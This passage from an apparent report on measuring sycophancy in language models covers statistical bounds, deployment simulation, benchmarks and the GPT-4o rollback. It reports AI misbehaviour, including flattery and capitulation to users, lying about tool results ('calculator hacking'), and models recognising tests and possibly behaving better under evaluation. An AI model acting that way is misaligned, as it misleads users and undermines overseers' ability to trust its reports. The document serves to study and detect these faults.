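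(1 − 0.6p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/(0.6n) = 5/n.

For 100,000 clean samples the bound rises from 0.003 to 0.005 per cent, or 50,000 cases a day at one billion responses.

This calculation assumes that the grader misses cases at random. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a model that graded automated agents handling customers' transactions, and found that it detected only about a fifth of the defect patterns. On one dataset it flagged nothing. If a grader caught a random 20 per cent of cases, the bound would be 15/n, but a grader that detects one pattern in five may miss the other four every time. Its sensitivity to those four would then be zero, and no number of clean samples would give a bound on how often they occur. Before relying on a zero count, a developer should plant known examples of each form of the behaviour among the responses and check that the grader finds them.

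### A margin instead of zero

A remaining rate that "does not differ significantly from zero" can still mean many cases. In the grader example, the interval runs from zero to just over 0.4 per cent, so it includes zero, but it is also compatible with four million cases a day at one billion daily responses. Labelling fewer responses widens the interval, which makes it easier to report no significant difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the phrase "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them it rested on a nonsignificant result.

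Sampling can show that a behaviour's rate is too small to matter, but not that it is exactly zero. Someone first has to decide what rate would matter. An *equivalence test* starts from the hypothesis that the rate is still at or above this margin, and the developer needs enough evidence to reject it. For a prevalence, this means that the upper bound must be below the margin. With a margin of 0.01 per cent, the interval up to 0.4 per cent fails, while the 100,000 clean samples with a 60 per cent sensitive grader pass because their upper bound is 0.005 per cent.

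A model can also pass a test of this kind despite one confirmed case. One case in those 100,000 samples would raise the bound to about 0.008 per cent, still below the margin. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, a report on animal disease in the European Union, makes a related point about tests designed to detect a given prevalence. If all the results are negative, the prevalence is probably below that threshold, but one positive doesn't show that it is above. An audit can also allow more room for error. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, so their detection limit was about 0.003 per cent despite some 700,000 conversations.

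The developer has to fix the margin before seeing the results, or a developer who gets a bound of 0.4 per cent will be tempted to choose a margin of 0.5. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis use the smallest effect that their sample could reliably detect. That is a poor rule for releasing a model, since a developer with a small test would get a lenient margin. It is better to base the margin on how much harm is tolerable. If a developer can tolerate 1,000 cases a day among a billion responses, the margin is one in a million. Meeting it takes three million clean, independent samples with a perfect grader, or five million with a grader whose sensitivity is 60 per cent. With that second grader, fifty samples per template and ρ = 0.2, it takes 54 million.

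Some measures can show a problem in either direction. Suppose a tester measures how much more often a model endorses a plan when the user loves it than when the user doubts it. A positive difference indicates sycophancy and a negative one overcorrection, so the margin needs two limits, say −2 and +2 percentage points. Lakens describes a procedure of two one-sided tests, which the model passes if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the limits. If the model endorses exactly half of 1,000 plans in each condition, the observed difference is zero, but the interval runs from −3.7 to +3.7 points and the test is inconclusive. With 4,000 plans in each condition and the same endorsement rate, the interval shrinks to about ±1.8 points and the model passes.

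### Extrapolating to behaviours too rare to sample

Few testers can grade millions of responses. Jones and colleagues get more information from a smaller set of queries by estimating each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. Two business plans may both get a sober reply on the first try, even if one would get gushing praise once in 50 tries and the other once in 50,000. A tester can estimate these chances by sampling many replies to each plan, or can calculate the chance of one exact reply from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens.

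The method then extrapolates from the riskiest queries. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, implies that the share S of queries scoring above ψ approaches a simple form at the top of the range:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores, then extend it to the score that only one query in n would exceed. Along the line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the elicitation probability exceeds 0.0006 per cent for one query in 100 and 0.03 per cent for one in 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 12 to 8, so the factor is two thirds. The forecast is about 0.5 per cent for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 3 per cent for the riskiest in 100,000.

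The researchers tested the forecasts on Claude models, using machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

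Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n responses shows the behaviour, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This chance can be high even when the chance for each query is low. With 100,000 queries at 0.003 per cent each, it is 95 per cent. The rule of three uses the same calculation to go from the number of clean samples to an upper bound on the rate.

The forecasts require test queries from the same distribution as deployment queries. If excited late-night messages bring out the flattery and the test set contains none, the fitted line carries no information about them. The ten highest scores must already follow the pattern of the extreme tail, and a few unusual queries can tilt a line fitted to only ten points. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion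 spans six. They expect the method to extend that far, but checking it directly would be too expensive.

Here too, a grader that wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of clean replies would make every harmless query appear to elicit the behaviour 0.5 per cent of the time, so people would again have to reread the flags. The method also needs some occurrences. Jones and colleagues drew 100 replies per query when they estimated the probabilities by repeated sampling, and raised this to 500 for substances where fewer than ten queries had produced the behaviour. A tester who still sees none has no line to fit and is left with the rule of three.

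## Do records of real use agree with the tests?

Once people are using a model, its developer can grade a sample of their conversations to check whether the behaviour is as rare there as in the tests. The best-known case where the two results differed is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI put each update through several checks before release. *Offline evaluations* scored the model on fixed sets of prompts about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length to see whether it felt right. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their patterns of use.

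The April update generally did well in offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy in their hands-on testing. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The company weighed the testers' concerns against the good evaluation and A/B test results and released the update.

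By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could tell from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a weekend of ordinary use covered far more kinds of conversation than any test set.

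The A/B test recorded real use but did not reveal the sycophancy, partly because it was not independent of the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test results were also based partly on this kind of rating, so any flattery that users liked would have counted as an improvement. OpenAI might have caught the problem by grading a random sample of replies from the test for sycophancy.

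OpenAI writes that people were also asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. A set of test prompts can therefore stop representing real use even if the model stays the same.

One case doesn't show that developers should trust their testers over their metrics, though OpenAI did resolve to give hands-on testing more weight. If testers feel that something is off about half of all updates, and most of those turn out fine, their unease is weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, and a record of what the testers thought of each one would help to show how reliable their unease is.

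### GPT-5 in tests and in traffic

OpenAI measured GPT-5's sycophancy both offline and in real use. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company scored responses to conversations representative of real traffic for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward in training. The offline evaluation used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad response. On this test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. Early A/B tests compared the fast model with GPT-4o on a random sample of replies to real users. Sycophancy was 69 per cent less prevalent in the fast model's replies to free users and 75 per cent less prevalent in its replies to paying users.

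The fall from 0.145 to 0.052 is a 64 per cent reduction, so the test and the early records agree quite well. The A/B design also strengthens the result because both models served people over the same period, so a change in what people asked about is unlikely to explain the difference.

OpenAI gave only the relative change in sycophancy, so we can't tell how much remained. A 75 per cent fall could take the rate from 20 to 5 per cent of replies, or from 0.4 to 0.1 per cent. The offline score doesn't provide the rate in real use either, because it comes from messages that could provoke sycophancy rather than a random sample. OpenAI also called the online figures preliminary, gave no margin of error for them and reported no online figures for the reasoning model.

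The agreement would be weaker evidence if the same kind of grader had produced the training reward, the offline score and the count from real traffic, since all three would then miss the same flattery. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, makes a similar objection. It accepts that less blatant sycophancy is a large improvement for now, but argues that training against the visible kind will eventually produce a more dangerous kind that users don't notice.

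### What the companies have published since

More than a year later, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* (October 2026) still cited OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. The article also reports that researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and that the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. As the article describes them, these results compare models and do not measure rates in real conversations.

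OpenAI has also published figures on related behaviours, such as how ChatGPT handles distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent. This is again a relative figure. Figures in later system cards may not come from real use. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, for example, come from offline evaluations unless the card notes otherwise.

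*Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (Infobae, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to the *New York Times*. Users ask for advice about life in about 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations, and nearly half of those concern conflicts with other people. OpenAI's model behaviour group found that ChatGPT could inflame users' emotions and that it gave firm answers to questions nobody can answer, such as whether a partner will love the user again. Infobae gives no rate for these faults.

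Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) reports absolute rates of sycophancy. Researchers sampled a million conversations, filtered them for unique users, and used a classifier to pick out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader then judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations. The rate was 25 per cent in conversations about relationships and 38 per cent in those about spirituality. It was also higher when users pushed back (18 per cent) than when they didn't (9 per cent).

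Personal guidance made up roughly 6 per cent of the sampled conversations, and 9 per cent of those were sycophantic, so sycophantic guidance came to about 0.5 per cent of all traffic (0.06 × 0.09). The rate was higher for conversations about relationships, where one in four was sycophantic. These were only 12 per cent of guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03, out of 0.09).

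These rates can't be compared with OpenAI's, even roughly, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted replies. If each reply has an independent 2 per cent chance of being sycophantic, about 18 per cent of ten-reply conversations will contain at least one sycophantic reply.

Anthropic used the findings to train its next models. Its researchers identified the kinds of pushback that made Claude sycophantic, such as giving a lot of one-sided detail, and built synthetic relationship conversations around them. Claude Opus 4.7 then showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. Anthropic measured this in what it calls a stress test, not in a new sample of ordinary traffic. The researchers took real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. They gave the new model part of each conversation, with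 the earlier replies presented as its own, and graded what it wrote next.

Starting from a sycophantic conversation makes the test harder, because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. But choosing conversations by their outcome makes it easier for a model to look improved. Suppose a model flatters in 30 per cent of its attempts at every conversation. If a tester keeps only the conversations in which it flattered and runs the same model again, the rate drops from 100 to 30 per cent without any fix. The comparison is therefore sound only if Opus 4.6 also wrote fresh replies to the same openings. Even then, a newer model has more room to look better on conversations selected because older models failed on them. Anthropic cautions that much changes between generations of a model, so it can't say how much the new training data contributed.

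### Replaying real conversations before release

A developer would prefer to know the rate in real use before releasing a model. *Deployment simulation* is an attempt to estimate it. Williams and colleagues, who developed the method at OpenAI, proceed in five steps:

1. They draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
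2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. A grader with fixed instructions counts each known kind, and its rate becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders count the same behaviours in real conversations with the new model.

The forecast estimates the prevalence r(M, D) using the new model as M, but it takes the contexts D from the previous model's users. It will be accurate if people bring similar conversations to the new model, and if the model runs in the replay as it would in the product.

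Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of four deployed models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All were from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, and they excluded business accounts, temporary chats and anything with an attached file. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours, from hateful content to lying about the results of a search.

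Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers registered a first set before the release, improved their method afterwards, and froze the final forecasts on 20 April 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

The forecasts did well overall. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically have a forecast of about 7 or 15. Williams and colleagues also checked how well the simulation predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common, and compared it with OpenAI's existing test for disallowed content, which uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 comparisons where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation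 predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92 per cent) and the existing test in 7 (54 per cent).

Three of the existing test's six misses concerned extremist content. No model failed any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change. In real conversations, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.1, fell to 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and rose to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. These rates are tiny, but they show that a test that no model fails can miss a change for the worse. The comparison is less decisive than the percentages suggest, because only 4 of the 13 cases involve the blind forecasts. The simulation was right in all four and the existing test in two.

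The simulation's average score for GPT-5.4 was no better than that of a much simpler method, which assumes that each behaviour will stay as common as it was in the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours. These included 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but only 3 of the 9 more stable ones. However, a developer finds out which behaviours changed that much only after the release.

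The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

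*Calculator hacking* is a training artifact, first seen in GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as though it had run a search. The study's best and worst results both involve this habit. When the researchers ran their audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, it would have revealed the habit before release, though nobody had known to look for it. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast that the rate would fall by about 85 per cent from the previous model's. It instead tripled, to 21 times the forecast, so a developer who trusted the simulation could have wrongly announced that the habit was nearly gone.

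To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the openings were now the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from how they ran the model. That caused most of the largest errors. If they had run the model exactly as it runs in real use, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference, since corrected, between the software that generated the replays and the software that serves users.

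It is harder to replay a conversation faithfully when the model uses tools, because the result of a search or a command depends on the state of the outside world at that moment. For coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge trying to tell the replay from the real record then picked the replay as the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Without these aids, it did so 11.6 per cent of the time.

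Sycophancy was not one of the 20 tracked behaviours. The two closest to it are encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusional beliefs. The simulation forecast a small fall in both, but both rose, emotional reliance by a factor of about 2.5. A forecast of sycophancy could still be right, but the successful forecasts for hateful content and lying about tools don't guarantee that.

The method could easily be used to measure sycophancy, since OpenAI notes that it can measure any property of a model's replies. Real conversation openings would include excited late-night messages that a tester might not think to write. But the method simulates only one reply. If the user has just objected, it can show whether the new model gives in, but the objection will be to something the old model said. In preliminary experiments, the researchers saw no meaningful gain from simulating several turns,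 though that may not hold for a habit that builds up over a long conversation. The method is also impractical for behaviours that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages.

Williams and colleagues also found a problem with comparing real conversations before and after a fix. They tracked each behaviour from week to week while the same model stayed in service, and it typically varied more within one deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt and changes in what people use the model for may explain some of this variation. If sycophancy falls by a third in the month after a release, for example, the cause could be the end of the school term. Serving both models to randomly chosen users at the same time, as in the GPT-5 measurement, avoids the problem.

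### What outsiders can check

Researchers outside the companies can't sample private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether public ones could substitute for them. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting others publish their chats. Because both researchers work at OpenAI, they could compare the rates in the replayed WildChat conversations with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

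The old WildChat conversations were more informative than one might expect. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that estimates from these chats were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. Tests with WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although no model in the original chats did this. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a given behaviour 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

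Individual estimates can be far off. Across five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider who measures 10 cases per 100,000 replies should therefore allow for a real rate of anywhere from about 1 to 110. Such estimates can distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but they can't confirm that a fix has halved the rate.

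WildChat would probably be less useful for capitulation, which can only occur after the user objects to an answer. In about two-thirds of the sampled conversations the user sent no more than two messages, and 3 per cent of the conversations were only a greeting. The errors in the estimates were also about 37 times as large for behaviours connected with tools and long tasks as for the rest.

Outsiders also lack the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its reply. Hiding this from the grader increased the average error for misaligned behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1 in the main study, though the difference could be due to chance. Lacking the reasoning could matter in some cases of suspected sycophancy, because it can show whether the model agreed with a user it knew was wrong or made an honest mistake.

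### Models that recognise a test

Test results can also differ from real use because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A model's ability or tendency to recognise tests is called *evaluation awareness*. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked it to sort them into tests and real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. It recognised the tests by their exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

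A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 remarked that someone was testing its alignment in 27 per cent of samples from tests for scheming, 1.2 per cent of samples from tests for cheating on tasks, and 0.018 per cent of real conversations. It never did so in the tests of coding and mathematics, though it could identify nearly all of those as tests when asked.

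Noticing a test also doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-5 before its release. It reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that the model's remarks showed awareness of alignment testing in 14 per cent of samples, and that those samples contained less deception overall. This pattern came from differences between the test scenarios, and within a single scenario there was no consistent link between awareness and deception. Apollo Research no longer regards the overall pattern as clear evidence that awareness made GPT-5 more honest, though it can't rule out that the model behaves better in tests than in deployment.

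Anthropic estimated the effect for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by altering the models' internal activations. A tester finds activation patterns that appear when the model recognises a test, weakens them while the model responds, and checks whether it misbehaves more often. If it does, recognising the test was probably suppressing the misbehaviour. Weakening these patterns can also disturb the model in other ways, so the tester should compare the result with that of an equally strong change to an unrelated pattern.

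The tests that GPT-5.2 sorted didn't include a sycophancy benchmark, but many sycophancy benchmarks would be easy to recognise as tests, because few real users write "I think the answer is B" above a multiple-choice chemistry question. A model could have learned to resist pressure in that format and still give way to a user who describes a quarrel with her sister. But evaluation awareness isn't needed to explain the GPT-4o failure, because nobody was measuring sycophancy before that release, so the model had no sycophancy test to recognise.

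### What users notice

User reports can reveal faults that nobody thought of in advance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find such faults at scale. The method uses reasoning models to review past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and judge whether something ChatGPT did might have caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The mistake became obvious only when the user reported losing all the data.

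Flattery usually pleases users. Someone who has just heard that her business plan is brilliant is unlikely to sound upset, so a search that begins with unhappy users will tend to miss her. Ratings have the same weakness, as the GPT-4o update showed. Users exposed that update because the flattery was heavy enough to annoy them. A milder version might have pleased them and stayed in place.

Complaints also don't measure prevalence, because nobody knows how many people saw the behaviour and said nothing. Complaints can fall because a fix worked, but also because users got used to the habit, moved to another product or no longer recognise it. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist found Reddit users divided over newer versions of ChatGPT. Some thought the flattery had noticeably decreased, some thought it was as bad as ever, and others thought it had only become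 harder to detect. All of them could be right about their own conversations, since the model, the settings and the user's history can differ.

The journalist then ran five small tests. ChatGPT refused to endorse the myth that people use only 10 per cent of their brains, even when she claimed to have researched the subject. It also advised her against quitting a secure job to build an app. By her count, it resisted in three tests, partly accommodated her in two and never gave in completely. That result is compatible with ChatGPT giving in completely as often as 45 per cent of the time, so we can conclude very little from it about the actual rate. The tests were more useful for finding a weak spot. When she asked ChatGPT to judge her intelligence from a single conversation, it rated her "clearly above average" and argued for this in detail before listing its reservations.

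A developer can best use a complaint to decide what to count. Sheahan reports a conversation in which ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking whether the user wanted it to continue, until the user told it to stop. Each question was harmless by itself, so a grader that read one reply at a time would have passed them all. The developer can instead write a grader that reads whole conversations, run it on random samples of conversations with the old and new models, and find out how often this happens to people who never complained.

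## Does the improvement hold under new prompts?

Records of real use mostly cover the contexts that are common today. A fix can work in all of them and still fail in a context that few users have reached yet. To find such failures, a developer has to write new prompts, and how those prompts differ from recorded ones matters.

Suppose a developer has trained a model on 5,000 short conversations in which a user defends a wrong answer in arithmetic. Another sum with another objection would be a new item of a familiar kind, whereas a new kind of context changes something all the training conversations shared, such as the subject, the language, the length or what the model knows about the user. Only a new kind of context can reveal a conditional artifact, because the artifact remains only in contexts the fix did not cover. If the model has learned to hold firm only in short English conversations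 about sums, another 10,000 of them will show no failures. The rule of three will then give a smaller upper bound on the failure rate, but the bound will apply only to conversations of that kind.

### Keeping whole families out of the fix

A *family* is a group of prompts that share a feature likely to affect the behaviour. For the assistant that praised business plans, one family might be tidy documents, another excited late-night messages, and another plans from a user whose stored profile says she hates criticism. The test then has four steps:

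1. Before working on the fix, the developer sorts the test prompts into families.
2. The developer sets some families aside completely. None of their prompts may enter the training data or influence the choice between versions.
3. The old and new models answer prompts from every family, and the same grader labels the replies.
4. The developer publishes the rate for each family, with the worst one beside the mean.

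Splitting the prompts at random would defeat the purpose, because nearly every family would then appear in both the training data and the test.

Suppose there are ten families of 50 prompts each, and the new model gushes at 20 per cent of the prompts in one family and at none in the other nine. Its mean rate is 2 per cent, the same as for a model that gushes at 2 per cent of the prompts in every family, but the new model fails one user in five in a particular kind of conversation. The mean also depends on which families the developer thought of. Adding ten families in which the model never gushes would halve the mean to 1 per cent without changing the model, and the rate in the worst family would still be 20 per cent.

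It also matters which prompt families the developer held out of training. If the developer trained on the nine clean families but not the bad one, the bad family is the only test of whether the fix generalizes, and the fix failed it. If the bad family was in the training data, the fix failed on prompts used in training.

The worst of ten results will look bad partly through luck. Suppose a model's true rate of gushing is 2 per cent in all ten families, and each family is tested with 50 prompts. The worst family would still show three or more cases (at least 6 per cent) in over half of all such tests. Ten cases out of 50 are far too many to explain by luck, but a developer who sees three should try fresh prompts from the same family before concluding anything. Once the developer trains on a bad family to fix the problem, the next test needs a new family in its place.

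### One situation in eight framings

Prompt families can differ by a single sentence. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) took situations from the ELEPHANT benchmark and gave nine open models eight versions of each, keeping the situation itself the same. One version is neutral. In six others, the user adds a line that sounds certain, sounds unsure, asks for reassurance, reports that other people agree, expresses distress, or reports that some people disagree. The last version asks the model to judge independently.

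Each response gets a label of 1 if it is sycophantic and 0 if not. The sensitivity score for a situation is the share of the 28 possible pairs of versions whose labels differ. If k of the eight responses are sycophantic, this comes to

score = k(8 − k) / 28.

The score is 0 if all eight labels agree, 0.25 if one differs from the other seven, and about 0.57, the maximum, if they split four and four. A model's score is the average over all situations.

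Requests for reassurance had the clearest effect. On a subset of the items, they made models agree with unsupported statements 22 percentage points more often than the neutral version did. They also made models 15 points more likely to clear a writer whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Asking for an independent judgment lowered these rates by 20 and 4 points, respectively, and mentioning that some people disagreed tended to lower them too. Distress raised the rate for the Reddit posts by 5 points but hardly changed the rate for the statements.

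A model can have a moderate baseline, meaning its rate under the neutral version, and still be very unstable. Two models could each agree with 50 of 100 statements under neutral framing. If one agrees with the same 50 under every framing, its sensitivity is zero. If the other agrees with a different set whenever the user's tone changes, its sensitivity could be anywhere up to 0.57. Llama-3.2-3B had a baseline of 50 per cent on such statements and a sensitivity of 0.23, about what it would score if, for every statement, its answer to one of the eight versions differed from its answer to the other seven.

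The score alone isn't enough to judge a fix, because a model that flatters the user under all eight framings gets a perfect zero, as Huang and colleagues point out. A model whose answers were coin tosses would average 0.5, so a developer should also run the neutral version several times to see how often the label changes by chance. The sycophancy rate under the worst framing is the most useful figure from this design for checking a claim that sycophancy has gone.

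### Long conversations

Each SyPS test consists of one message and one reply. *Beacon* (Pandey, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) also deliberately leaves out conversational context, and has models choose between two prepared answers to a single prompt. This isolates a fixed preference for agreement, but it can't detect a habit of agreeing that builds up over a conversation. Such a habit is plausible because training on short exchanges includes no examples of a tenth objection, and each small concession becomes part of the text that the model continues from.

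*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a user who is mistaken and never gives in. The simulated user read each reply, picked one of 24 tactics and wrote a new one-sentence challenge, for up to 25 turns. Each of the 200 conversations per tested model began with a question based on a false fact or a stereotype. A model was counted as collapsing when it asserted the user's premise as a general truth in its own voice. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the model had collapsed by turn 5 and by turn 25.

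| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

These percentages count every collapse so far, so they can only rise as conversations get longer, and the timing of the collapses is more informative. Two-thirds of Gemini's collapses over stereotypes came within five turns, so a short test would have exposed the fault. All of GPT-5.6 Terra's came later. A tester who stopped after five turns would have seen 100 clean conversations and calculated an upper bound of 3 per cent on the collapse rate, which would have been correct for five-turn conversations.

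The figures for false facts include the 2 to 8 per cent of conversations in which the model never stated the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the conversations, including its own, though a human labeller agreed with it on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

Few people argue one point 25 times, and in *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) simulated more ordinary conversations, in which a user with a back story sends five messages and steers towards the answer she wants. Eight current models showed sycophancy in 26 to 64 per cent of 390 scenarios, and 94 per cent of the failures that the judge cited came after the first reply. A test of first replies would therefore have missed nearly all of the failures. This doesn't show that length alone makes a model more sycophantic, because an even spread over the five replies would put 80 per cent of failures after the first, and the simulated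 users pressed harder as they went on. The sycophancy rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers built two candidates for each scenario and preferred one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed.

### Stored memory and user profiles

Many assistants now store facts about a user and add them to the start of each new conversation. The model can then infer what the user would like to hear before she expresses an opinion. A benchmark that starts every conversation with an empty memory cannot detect this.

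Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether a user's past conversations make models more agreeable when giving that user personal advice. They collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people, about 90 queries each. A memory profile distilled from the conversations raised agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15 per cent more agreeable even after synthetic conversations unrelated to the user, so some of the effect may come from having any context at all.

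Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these explanations in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They gave 14 models messages that invited unwarranted agreement, each message written for a particular fictional person. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Someone else's profile changed little, and a long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.5 points. So the increase came from personal content that fitted the user, not from extra text. The matching profile raised the rate in every model, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus compared with 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The profile had a smaller effect when a long conversation separated it from the message, so a test should also vary the profile's position.

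Memory can also affect a model's answers to factual questions. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed a mistaken memory before the question, for example that the user's school had taught her that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then followed the mistake in 52 per cent of its answers, up from 24 per cent.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median failure rate of about 97 per cent across 18 models with stored memories. This figure doesn't estimate prevalence, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a sample as failed if any one of three replies was sycophantic. Under that rule, a model that gives a sycophantic reply 60 per cent of the time would fail 94 per cent of samples (1 − 0.4³). Searching for failures is still a good way to find a family of prompts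 that makes a model fail, provided that the developer then measures the failure rate on fresh prompts from that family.

When Pulipaka and colleagues filtered the memories, passing on only those that closely resembled the question, sycophancy failures fell from 88 to 14 per cent, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20 to 97 per cent. The filter also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it only masks the sycophancy.

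### Other languages and other kinds of advice

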